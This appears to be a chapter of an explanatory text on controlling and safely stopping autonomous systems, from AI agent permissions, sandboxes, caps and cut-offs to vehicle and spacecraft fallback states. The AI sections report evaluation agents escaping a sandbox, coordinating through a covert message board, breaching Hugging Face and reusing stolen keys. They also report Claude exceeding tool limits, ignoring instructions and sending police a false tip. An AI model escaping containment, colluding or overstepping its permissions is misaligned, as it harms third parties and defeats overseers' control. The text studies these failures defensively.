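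Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. An agent that may read confidential files and send e-mail can send those files to a stranger, because each step passes when checked on its own. Tallam's design therefore keeps a record of the session and can withdraw permission to e-mail outsiders once the agent has opened a confidential file. The design also offers milder responses than refusal, such as pausing the agent, narrowing its permissions or asking a person. An action goes ahead only if every relevant control approves it, which engineers call *failing closed*.

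The core of Tallam's system takes less than ten microseconds to reach a decision, so speed should be no obstacle. But Tallam has not yet tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents. Even a perfect version would not prevent every harmful action, because an agent that pays invoices must have permission to pay and could use it to pay a fraudulent invoice.

### Network isolation

Network isolation limits which computers a system can contact. Developers often run AI agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and block all outgoing traffic except to a short list of destinations. A misbehaving agent then cannot attack outsiders or send them stolen data, as long as the isolation is set up correctly and the approved destinations are safe.

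Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of its hacking ability. Another organisation had built the tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

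A second barrier would have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. The second barrier has to be independent of the first, because if both read their settings from the same file, one typing error can disable both.

### Caps and cut-offs

A cap limits how much a system can do in a given time. A common type, known as a token bucket, allows an initial burst of *b* actions and then *r* more per minute, so the largest number of actions possible in *t* minutes is

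N = b + rt

Capping how fast an agent can send messages limits the harm it can do before someone intervenes. Suppose a faulty agent starts sending offensive e-mails to customers, and nobody stops it for 30 minutes. If the cap allows 10 messages at once and then one per minute, at most 40 customers receive one. Without the cap, an agent sending five a second would reach 9,000.

Caps on spending work in the same way as caps on the number of actions, and both need to cover the whole group of agents. If 1,200 agents each have a limit of £50 a day, together they can spend £60,000 a day. A cap on the number of actions doesn't prevent a single disastrous action, such as deleting a database, and it holds back useful work along with harmful work. Under such a cap, an agent that warns households about a flood could reach only 40 of them in the first half hour.

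An automatic cut-off removes a system's power, network connection or permissions when a monitor detects that the system has crossed a limit. Unlike a Simplex switch, it does not hand control to a backup. A cut-off can stop damage much faster than a person can, but it depends on the monitor working correctly, and some systems are dangerous when they stop.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, several of these limits failed together at OpenAI. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service for downloading software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

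The agents found flaws in the service and exploited them to get out. They also used the service to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes through the shared service and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
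| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened an incident on 5 July, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
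| 11–13 July | Broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | A security alert led staff to investigate and start stopping the evaluations |
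| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and announced this on 21 July |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, analysed the agents' records at OpenAI's request. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they counted 1,200 agents that posted about 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

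Detection had at least partly worked in June. The on-call staff knew that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network, but they did not think this required a stop. The people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant, and they treated the problem as a compromised service and repaired it. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

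The repair had removed a known flaw but left the agents with the same tasks and the same kind of service to exploit. Some of them also had practice, because OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use. Once the old way to leave messages was gone, its agents found a new one.

Keys and accounts that an agent has obtained can still work after the agent is stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had stored on the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. To contain an agent, its operator therefore has to end its run and cancel any keys and accounts it may have obtained.

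### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had AI monitors that could have helped. They check a model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces as it works. The company ran them on most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not on these evaluations. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, people familiar with the company's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default, and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

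OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate comes from running the system on records of the incident. It may be somewhat generous, because the company had by then improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one in June received. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

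OpenAI has since extended the monitors to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under a new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity when the most serious alerts come in, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The events of 19 July illustrate how much difference this might make. The alert came at 12.03 p.m. UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluations at 5.37 p.m., more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a company store at 2.43, took control of the underlying machine at 3.59 and created an administrator account at 4.48. A pause at 12.33, half an hour after the alert, would have come before all three.

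Software can still do a lot in 30 minutes. Between 4.35 and 5 p.m. that day, agents created the administrator account and took over parts of the system that ran the evaluation. OpenAI's target for notifying staff is also 30 minutes after a monitor picks up a concern, so the whole process could take an hour even if everyone meets the targets. The company is working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert quickly, and says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

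### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic disclosed a set of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved American government sites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

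*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to make up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip through the site's form, writing that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone near the scene. The police system marked the message as spam, and nobody investigated it.

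Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions, like a monitor's written rules, covers only what its writers anticipated. A list of permitted actions is safer. If the tool had only been able to read pages, the model could not have sent the tip, however it interpreted its instructions.

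In another case, the model was instructed to stop before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them anyway. The instruction did cover this action, but nothing outside the model enforced it. Instructions can make a harmful action less likely, while a permission system can block the action even if the model attempts it.

*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". One spam message did little harm, but late discovery gives similar mistakes time to accumulate. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Waymo took the same approach when it suspended freeway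 driving.

### When to stop without asking

One reason for automatic shutdown is speed, and another is that people misjudge alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff did so in June, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments. An automatic cut-off stops the system without anyone having to weigh the inconvenience of stopping it against a danger that may look remote at the time.

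The case against it is that a cut-off treats false alarms like real ones, and when serious faults are rare, most alarms may be false. Whether this matters depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that an immediate stop would prevent and *C* the cost of a needless stop. On average, stopping at once is better than carrying on if

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a needless stop during an evaluation wastes £2,000 of computing time, and stopping a real escape prevents £2 million of damage. Automatic stops then pay for themselves if at least one alarm in about 1,000 is real. If the agent instead schedules a hospital's operations and a needless stop costs £200,000, at least one alarm in 11 would have to be real, assuming that stopping an escape still prevents £2 million of damage.

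Evaluations are a good place to start using automatic cut-offs, because nobody outside the company running them depends on them and most can be restarted the next day. Anthropic already uses a cut-off in its evaluations. When its monitor detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has not published how often the cut-off is triggered needlessly.

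A broad search that Anthropic ran after its incidents shows why the choice of trigger for a cut-off matters. The first stage checked about 481 million transcripts of its models' actions for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. If the first stage had triggered a cut-off, it would have stopped the model in nearly one transcript in 50, or about 2.3 million transcripts for every serious incident. That stage was only a coarse filter for a slower review, but a cut-off has to rely on evidence available within seconds, which is often coarse too.

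A system can cut an agent's internet access at the first suspicious sign, let the agent keep working on local files, and end the run only if a slower check confirms the problem. Because such partial measures exist, it is rarely necessary to choose between stopping everything and waiting for a person, and OpenAI plans responses of different strengths for this reason. Even a brief pause can leave a customer's records inconsistent if the agent is halfway through changing them, and some of the agent's actions may then need to be reversed.

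### Who chose the conditions

News reports often described OpenAI's agents as having "gone rogue". In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects that this description treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Singh compares the decision to resume the evaluations with the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Before that disaster, engineers and managers had repeatedly judged known problems acceptable, and each decision to proceed made the next one easier.

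Considerable evidence supports this argument. OpenAI chose to run the evaluations without its monitors and with shared access to the download service. It also gave the agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. By the formula for harm, a new protective layer with 99% coverage would have the same effect.

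But the agents' behaviour mattered too. Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part, while others under the same conditions noted that they were probably exceeding their authority and continued. The company had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. Even if an operator had made better choices, the agents could still have escaped, though the escape would probably have been smaller and shorter.

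Singh recommends giving a safety team the power to refuse a restart until there is enough evidence that the safeguards will hold, and recording the reasons whenever work resumes. OpenAI says it is clarifying the rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Outsiders still know little about why the evaluations resumed on 7 July. METR had access to more than 1,000 of the agents' transcripts, but the agreed scope of its investigation excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

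## Stopping or falling back to a safer state

OpenAI could have paused its evaluation at almost any moment and lost little more than computing time. A physical machine is harder to stop safely. A car may come to rest in a motorway lane, and a spacecraft keeps moving after its engine shuts down. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which state the machine should fall back to, how it will reach that state and how it will leave it.

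### What still works after a fault

Engineers classify designs by what a system can still do after a component fails. Suppose the front camera on a driverless shuttle bus fails. A *fail-safe* bus ends the trip and moves to a state without unreasonable risk, such as being parked in a lay-by. A *fail-degraded* bus continues on radar alone at 20 kilometres an hour. A *fail-operational* bus uses an equally good second camera and finishes the trip as normal.

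Specialists use the term "fail-operational" inconsistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that some publications call a car fail-operational if it carries on normally despite a fault, while others require only that it keep working well enough to bring itself to a stop. A city that ordered fail-operational buses could therefore receive vehicles that pull over after a camera fault instead of finishing their route.

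The label also depends on the part and the situation. A navigation computer that shuts itself off when it detects a fault can no longer navigate, but a bus with two of them can keep driving with the other. Stolte and colleagues cite a rule from nuclear safety that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. Lorry brakes that clamp shut when they lose air pressure are fail-safe on a hill, but they are dangerous if they stop the lorry on a railway crossing.

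### The least risky place to stop

For a driverless car, the fallback is a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. The risk is minimal only relative to the options available at that moment. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) distinguishes this condition from a *safe state*, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. If a car breaks down in a long tunnel with no shoulder, it may have nowhere better to stop than its lane, where it is in a minimal risk condition but not a safe state.

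Suppose a car on a motorway develops a fault but can still drive slowly, and a recovery truck needs 30 minutes to reach it. The table gives invented figures for serious collisions per 10,000 such breakdowns.

| Option | Risk while moving there | Risk while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Drive slowly to the next exit | 12 | 0 | 12 |

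The shoulder is the best choice here, but it is still not a safe state if regulators accept a risk of no more than one in 10,000. The ranking also changes easily. If the truck can arrive in four minutes, staying in the lane carries a risk of 4, compared with 5.2 for moving to the shoulder. If the fault affects the steering and raises the risk of crossing to the shoulder to 40, the car should stay where it is or, if it can do so safely, drive straight on to the exit.

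Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare the same three options without giving figures. They consider a stop in a motorway lane unsafe in most cases, which is a strong reason to move the car. But during the move, a remote operator's connection may drop, or the car may swerve into the next lane or confuse drivers who expect it to stay put. On slower roads, drivers are more used to stopped vehicles and have more time to avoid them, so a car at the roadside can usually wait there for help.

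Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive where it could not stop with acceptable risk, even if it can handle the driving. Under that rule, a car that can drive through the tunnel without difficulty would still have to take another route. This would make stops safer, but it would also rule out some useful roads because of rare faults.

### When the connection drops

A remotely driven car can lose its connection to the operator anywhere. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator to steer it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the car's own software is in conditions it was not designed for, so neither can be relied on to find a good place to stop.

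The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers concluded that this could be unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle close behind. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres a second (about 50 kilometres an hour) and another follows 14 metres behind at the same speed, with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the second driver then brakes equally hard, the second car still hits the first at about 10.6 metres a second.

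If the front car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the second driver can stop in time, but the front car travels 33 metres before it stops, instead of 12. If it cannot interpret the roadworks around it, it may hit somebody in the extra 21 metres.

Brettin and colleagues propose using remote operators only where a dedicated onboard system can bring the car to an acceptable stop without their help. The safety argument then depends on equipment in the car rather than on a mobile network, whose reliability is almost impossible to guarantee. They have so far worked through only one example, which does not show how many roads this restriction would exclude.

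A drone's owner has to choose a lost-link procedure before take-off. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, can hold position, return to the launch point, land at once, or cut the motors. A typical procedure is to wait a few seconds in case the link comes back, climb high enough to clear obstacles, and fly home.

Landing nearby is sometimes safer for a drone than flying home. A drone that is 6 kilometres from home and flies at 15 metres a second gets back in less than seven minutes in still air. A headwind of 5 metres a second lengthens the trip to ten minutes. If the battery will last only eight minutes in that wind, the drone should land nearby, unless there is a river or a crowd below.

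The lost-link procedure can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. The New York Times reported that a software fault kept it from following its lost-link procedure, and it flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. Since nobody can correct the procedure while it runs, engineers should test it at least as thoroughly as normal flight.

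### How a spacecraft enters safe mode

Safe mode preserves a spacecraft's essential functions until people on the ground can look at the problem (*Space AI*, 2025). NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calls it the programmed precaution for a condition that has no more specific response (*Rebooting Resembles February Event*, 2009).

In safe mode, a spacecraft abandons its planned commands, often restarts its computer, and turns off its science instruments and other inessential equipment. It then turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its temperature within limits and waits for commands from Earth. According to doc.surf's *Safe mode in spacecraft*, the trigger may be a broken part, a reading far out of range or a false signal caused by a cosmic ray. It may also be a long period without any command, so safe mode can serve as a lost-link procedure.

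Safe mode suits a spacecraft in open space, which can usually coast for days without hitting anything, but it can be dangerous if one of its assumptions is wrong. In November 2006, a solar panel on NASA's Mars Global Surveyor jammed after controllers had sent commands to the wrong memory address months earlier. The orbiter entered safe mode at an angle that exposed a battery to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated. The charging system treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the charging current. NASA's investigators concluded that both batteries probably ran down within about 12 hours. The addressing mistake had also left the main antenna pointing the wrong way, so controllers could not see what was happening.

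### What 240 safe-mode events show

The best evidence on safe mode comes from a database of 240 events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, the earliest of which, Galileo, launched in 1989. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey) uses the database to model how often spacecraft enter safe mode and how long they take to recover. According to *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018), only about 180 records of the time between events and about 120 of the recovery time were valid.

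For the time between events, they fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers often use for failures. The chance that the next event has happened by time *t* is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β]

Here θ (theta), about 228 days, sets the timescale, and β (beta), about 0.87, sets the shape. For recovery, a mixture of two such curves fitted better. The table shows the chances calculated from these fits.

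| Days since the last event | Chance that another has happened | Days since entering safe mode | Chance of having recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 1 | 29% |
| 100 | 39% | 2 | 57% |
| 200 | 59% | 3 | 75% |
| 400 | 80% | 7 | 94% |

On average, a spacecraft enters safe mode every 245 days and takes about 56 hours to recover. JPL's *Orbiter Enters, Then Exits, Standby Safe Mode* (2012) reports that Mars Odyssey recovered after only about 21 hours. About 5% of recoveries form a separate group that takes around nine days. These times come only from spacecraft that recovered, so they do not reflect the risk of a loss like Mars Global Surveyor's.

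Because β is below 1, the daily risk of another event falls over time and is about 36% lower on day 300 than on day 10. Engineers may be fixing the causes, but the decline could also come from treating 21 different spacecraft as one population. Trouble-prone craft account for most of the short gaps between events, leaving mostly reliable craft in the long ones, so the combined risk would fall even if no single craft improved.

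The database lists each event's cause as the space environment, hardware, software, operations or unknown. Events with unknown causes seem to fall into two groups, one coming within about 100 days of the previous event and the other spread over as much as 700 days. A recurring undiagnosed fault could produce the early group, though Pujari considers the question open. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Chien and colleagues, 2019) argues that onboard software that diagnoses hardware faults would help a spacecraft restore lost functions and spend more time observing.

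The database averages suggest that a spacecraft spends about 1% of its time recovering, or 56 hours in every 245 days. The full outage can be longer, because it also includes the delay before anyone on Earth notices the event and the time to resume normal work.

Pujari and colleagues included those delays when they simulated a six-year mission for a proposed Mars orbiter. They assumed that the orbiter would be in contact with Earth every three days and would take 12 hours to resume normal operations. They ran a million simulated missions with each of three models. In 99.7% of the runs, the orbiter lost less than 82 days (3.7% of the mission) under the most optimistic model and less than 85 days (3.9%) under the most pessimistic.

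The models give matching totals but divide them differently. At that 99.7% level, the two Weibull models give 19 events and single outages of about 13 days. The third, a machine-learning method called a Gaussian process, gives 11 events and single outages of about 18 days. A mission that can tolerate many short interruptions might not survive one that lasts 18 days. The Gaussian process also predicts timing poorly. When Pujari and colleagues tested it on events outside its training data, its typical error in predicting the next gap was about 263 days, longer than the average gap.

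### Juno's two events in one morning

NASA's Juno spacecraft, which orbits Jupiter, entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025. According to JPL's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), the first event came about an hour before the craft's 71st close pass of the planet and the second 45 minutes after it. Each time, Juno restarted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth. Early evidence suggested that the cause was Jupiter's radiation belts, which the craft was crossing.

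Juno regained full capability, as it had after its two earlier events, in 2016 and 2022. Four events in almost nine years is a good record, because a craft at the database's average rate would have had about 13. The main loss in April was scientific data, because the instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. Another close pass was due on 7 May.

The timing shows a weakness in the models, which treat events as independent and leave out those that follow directly from one another. The fitted curve puts the chance of a second event within two hours at about one in 1,000, but radiation that upsets a computer on the way in may well do so again on the way out.

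A fallback has to work even if it is triggered twice in quick succession. JPL's *Preventive Care Continues; Science on Hold* (2009) reports that engineers studied four safe-mode events on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and found that further events could expose a weakness. They suspended the orbiter's science work while they developed extra protection.

### When stopping is the wrong response

Juno could try again on its next orbit, but a spacecraft arriving at its destination may get only one chance to slow down. On 20 December 1998, NASA's NEAR spacecraft fired its main engine to prepare for entering orbit around the asteroid Eros. The onboard computer shut the engine down within seconds because sideways acceleration exceeded a limit. A review board found that engineers had set the limit too low for the engine's normal start-up. Controllers lost contact for 27 hours, and NEAR flew past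 Eros three days after the failed burn. It had enough fuel left for another approach and entered orbit in February 2000, more than a year late.

Under the earlier rule for automatic cut-offs, which compares the cost of a needless stop with the harm that a justified stop prevents, the limit should depend on the phase of the mission. Suppose a spacecraft worth £1 billion would be lost if it carried on with a real fault. While it is coasting between planets, a stop costs £1 million, so it should stop if the alarm is at least 0.1% likely to be real. During the burn into orbit, a stop costs £800 million because the craft will probably never get another chance to enter orbit. A justified stop then saves only £200 million, so the craft should stop only if the alarm is at least 80% likely to be real.

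Raising the limit leaves the spacecraft exposed to real faults, so some missions also carry spares that take over during the burn. Cassini had two main engines when it arrived at Saturn in 2004, and its computer could switch to the second without waiting for Earth. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021) lists fast flybys as another case that needs fail-operational equipment, which keeps working after a fault, because the spacecraft may pass its target before people can help.

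Spacecraft with electric thrusters have a slower version of the same problem. The thrusters are so weak that they may need to run for weeks or months, and safe mode turns them off. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) warns that missing a stretch of thrust can end a mission, especially just before a flyby. Planners can allow enough time and fuel to make up the missed thrust.

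*Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) accounts for missed burns when calculating how to hold an orbit. Its model switches a spacecraft between working and failed states, with constant chances of failure and recovery. This simplification agrees quite well with the safe-mode database. With an average recovery time of 56 hours, a constant chance of recovery would leave 5% of spacecraft still in safe mode after a week, compared with 6% under the better-fitting curve.

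Cars can also do harm by stopping, even if they hit nothing. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance crew until responders steered it away by hand. In 2024, several driverless cars in the same city pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. These cars may have lowered their own risk of a crash while increasing the danger to other people.

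Tandon and colleagues argue that cars need to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and other responders. This ability would probably have helped in the shooting case. But they collected only stops that went wrong, so their cases cannot show how often stopping is harmful or how many crashes it prevents.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. According to the order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, the car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

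Cruise's recall report says that the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to get out of traffic after a side impact. That would have been sensible in many crashes, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

Tandon and colleagues include this crash in their list of stopping incidents, but the stop did not cause the dragging. The car had already come to a stable stop, and then moved again to reach a position that would normally be less risky. As in the motorway example, the best choice depended on the risk of moving, which the car's software did not correctly assess.

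A cautious rule would keep a car still after any collision until somebody has checked around and beneath it. Minor bumps would then block lanes more often, but that seems acceptable when a person may be underneath. A remote assistant doing the check would need a camera view that shows the area.

### Starting again after a stop

Kröger and Brettin list 27 reasons why a driverless car might stop, in three groups. Seventeen are problems that occur within the conditions the car was designed for, such as a software error, a lost radio connection or sudden ice. Four involve reaching the limits of those conditions, and six are events that the designers did not consider or expected to be milder. The reason for a stop affects how the car can restart. A car that stopped for heavy rain may be able to continue when the rain ends, while one with a failed power supply needs a repair or a tow.

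The rules cover restarting in much less detail than stopping. Under the EU's regulation, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a person, or both confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin find no instructions for what to do if the cause remains, or if the fault is partial, such as the loss of a backup power supply. The standard ISO 23793-1:2024 always requires human interaction before the car resumes. A car that restarted after only its own checks could therefore comply with the EU regulation but violate the standard.

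To see what a remote operator would face, Kröger and Brettin drew up decision trees for five of the reasons in two sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. In most cases, the car could stop safely. On many paths it then returned to traffic temporarily, sometimes with part of the driving system still defective. The trees show which decisions can arise but not how likely they are, and they cover only private cars. A fleet might also run out of room on the shoulder, or run out of people to respond to its cars, as Waymo's did in San Francisco.

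Software that has misjudged a situation may also misjudge whether it is over, as the Cruise car did, so there is good reason to involve a person. But an operator who relies on the stopped car's sensors may repeat the car's errors, and people can also make a recoverable fault much worse.

In June 1998, a false alarm put SOHO, a European and American spacecraft that observes the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, into its emergency mode, in which it uses thrusters to face the Sun. A joint investigation by NASA and the European Space Agency traced the false alarm to routine maintenance on 24 June. The maintenance had left one of SOHO's gyroscopes, which measure rotation, on a setting that made its readings 20 times too high.

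The controllers corrected the setting and began the recovery. They did not realise that a second gyroscope, which the emergency mode used to control the craft's roll, was no longer spinning. A revised set of commands had turned it off to reduce wear and had left out the instruction to restart it. The thrusters responded to the gyroscope's false readings and made SOHO roll faster and faster.

The corrected gyroscope detected the roll and triggered the emergency mode again. The controllers saw that the two instruments gave different readings, decided that the working one was faulty, and switched it off. SOHO then spun out of control, its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and the controllers lost contact early on 25 June. Radar located the craft a month later, and it took about four months to restore normal operation.

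The investigators found no fault in the spacecraft. They concluded that the controllers could have prevented the loss at any time during the emergency, which lasted more than five hours, by checking whether the second gyroscope was spinning.

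## Diagnosing, reconfiguring and repairing machines

When two gyroscopes on the SOHO spacecraft gave conflicting readings, its controllers switched off the one that worked. A conflict between two instruments shows that something is wrong but not which instrument is faulty. An unattended machine has to identify the faulty part by itself before it can repair anything, because installing a spare doesn't help if it replaces the wrong part.

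### Finding the faulty part

*Fault isolation* means working out which part has failed. The usual method is to list the possible faults in advance, predict what each would do to every sensor, and look for the prediction that matches the readings.

Suppose a spacecraft turns using a reaction wheel, a heavy wheel that makes the craft rotate one way by spinning up the other way. One sensor measures the current in the wheel's motor, another measures the wheel's speed, and a gyroscope measures the craft's rotation. The table shows what the sensors would read after the computer orders a stationary wheel to spin up.

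| Fault | Motor current | Wheel speed | Craft's rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Rises | Changes |
| Current sensor dead | Zero | Rises | Changes |
| Speed sensor dead | Normal | Zero | Changes |
| Gyroscope dead | Normal | Rises | No change |
| Wheel jammed | High | Zero | No change |
| Motor wiring broken | Zero | Zero | No change |
| Power switch stuck off | Zero | Zero | No change |

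If only the speed reading is wrong, the speed sensor is at fault, because a wheel that wasn't turning could not have rotated the craft. The last two rows are identical, so the computer cannot tell those faults apart from these readings alone, but it can do so by sending power through a backup switch. If the wheel now spins, the main switch has failed and the wheel is still usable. If the current stays at zero, the wiring is probably broken and the craft needs another wheel.

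Engineers call a set of parts whose faults look alike an *ambiguity group*. An extra sensor can split such a group, as a voltage sensor between the switch and the motor would separate the last two rows without a test. Tests are cheaper than sensors but can be risky, since spinning a wheel may turn the antenna away from Earth. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş et al., 2025) describes earlier research on a planner that chooses test actions while limiting the risk of a collision. On a spacecraft simulator, the planner isolated faults faster than methods that relied on observation alone.

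A similar comparison has worked on a real satellite, InnoCube, whose reaction wheels sometimes took up to about 20 seconds to start. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), comparing the commands with the wheel speeds and the satellite's orientation distinguished these delays from mere spikes in the measurements.

The method recognises only faults that somebody has listed, and two faults together can produce the same readings as a third. For example, a jammed wheel with a dead current sensor looks the same as broken wiring.

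### Spares, votes and shared work

Once a machine has identified the failed part, it can *reconfigure*, or rearrange the parts that still work. The simplest way is to switch to a spare, as Perseverance did with its radio.

The value of a spare depends heavily on the diagnosis. Suppose a part fails on 1% of missions. With an equally reliable spare and perfect switching, both fail on one mission in 10,000. If the machine detects the failure and switches correctly only 95% of the time, about six missions in 10,000 fail, and on about five of those six the spare worked but was never used.

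Voting lets a system tolerate a fault without diagnosing it. If three altimeters on a drone read 40, 41 and 95 metres, the computer can take the middle value and fly on without knowing what is wrong with the third. This requires at least three altimeters, because if there are only two and they disagree, the computer can't tell from the readings alone which one is wrong. Voting does not protect against a common-cause failure, such as the same software bug in all three altimeters.

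When an actuator such as a motor or thruster fails, the machine may be able to divide its work among the others. Suppose an underwater vehicle has two thrusters on each side, all equally far from its centre line, and each can push with up to 50 newtons. At cruising speed, each pushes with 30. If one on the left fails, the right side pushes twice as hard as the left and the vehicle turns. The computer can correct this by raising the remaining left thruster to 50 newtons and lowering the two on the right to 25 each.

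The vehicle now travels straight with 100 newtons of thrust instead of 120. But its maximum thrust has fallen from 200 newtons to 100, and the route-planning program needs the new limit. Otherwise it may plan a route against a current that the vehicle can no longer overcome.

Some reconfigurations take people a long time to work out. When the mechanism that extends the Curiosity rover's drill stalled on Mars, engineers had to find a way to drill with the rover's existing hardware, using its arm. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports that the rover collected its first sample with the new method 521 Martian days after the stall, or about one and a half Earth years.

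### When computers send conflicting messages

Three copies are enough if a trusted voter receives all their values. Sometimes there is no such voter, and several computers have to reach agreement by exchanging messages. A faulty computer may then send different values to different recipients. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this problem in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982). In their basic setting, where a computer can misreport what another one sent, tolerating *f* faulty computers takes at least

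3*f* + 1

computers in total. That means four computers for one faulty one and seven for two.

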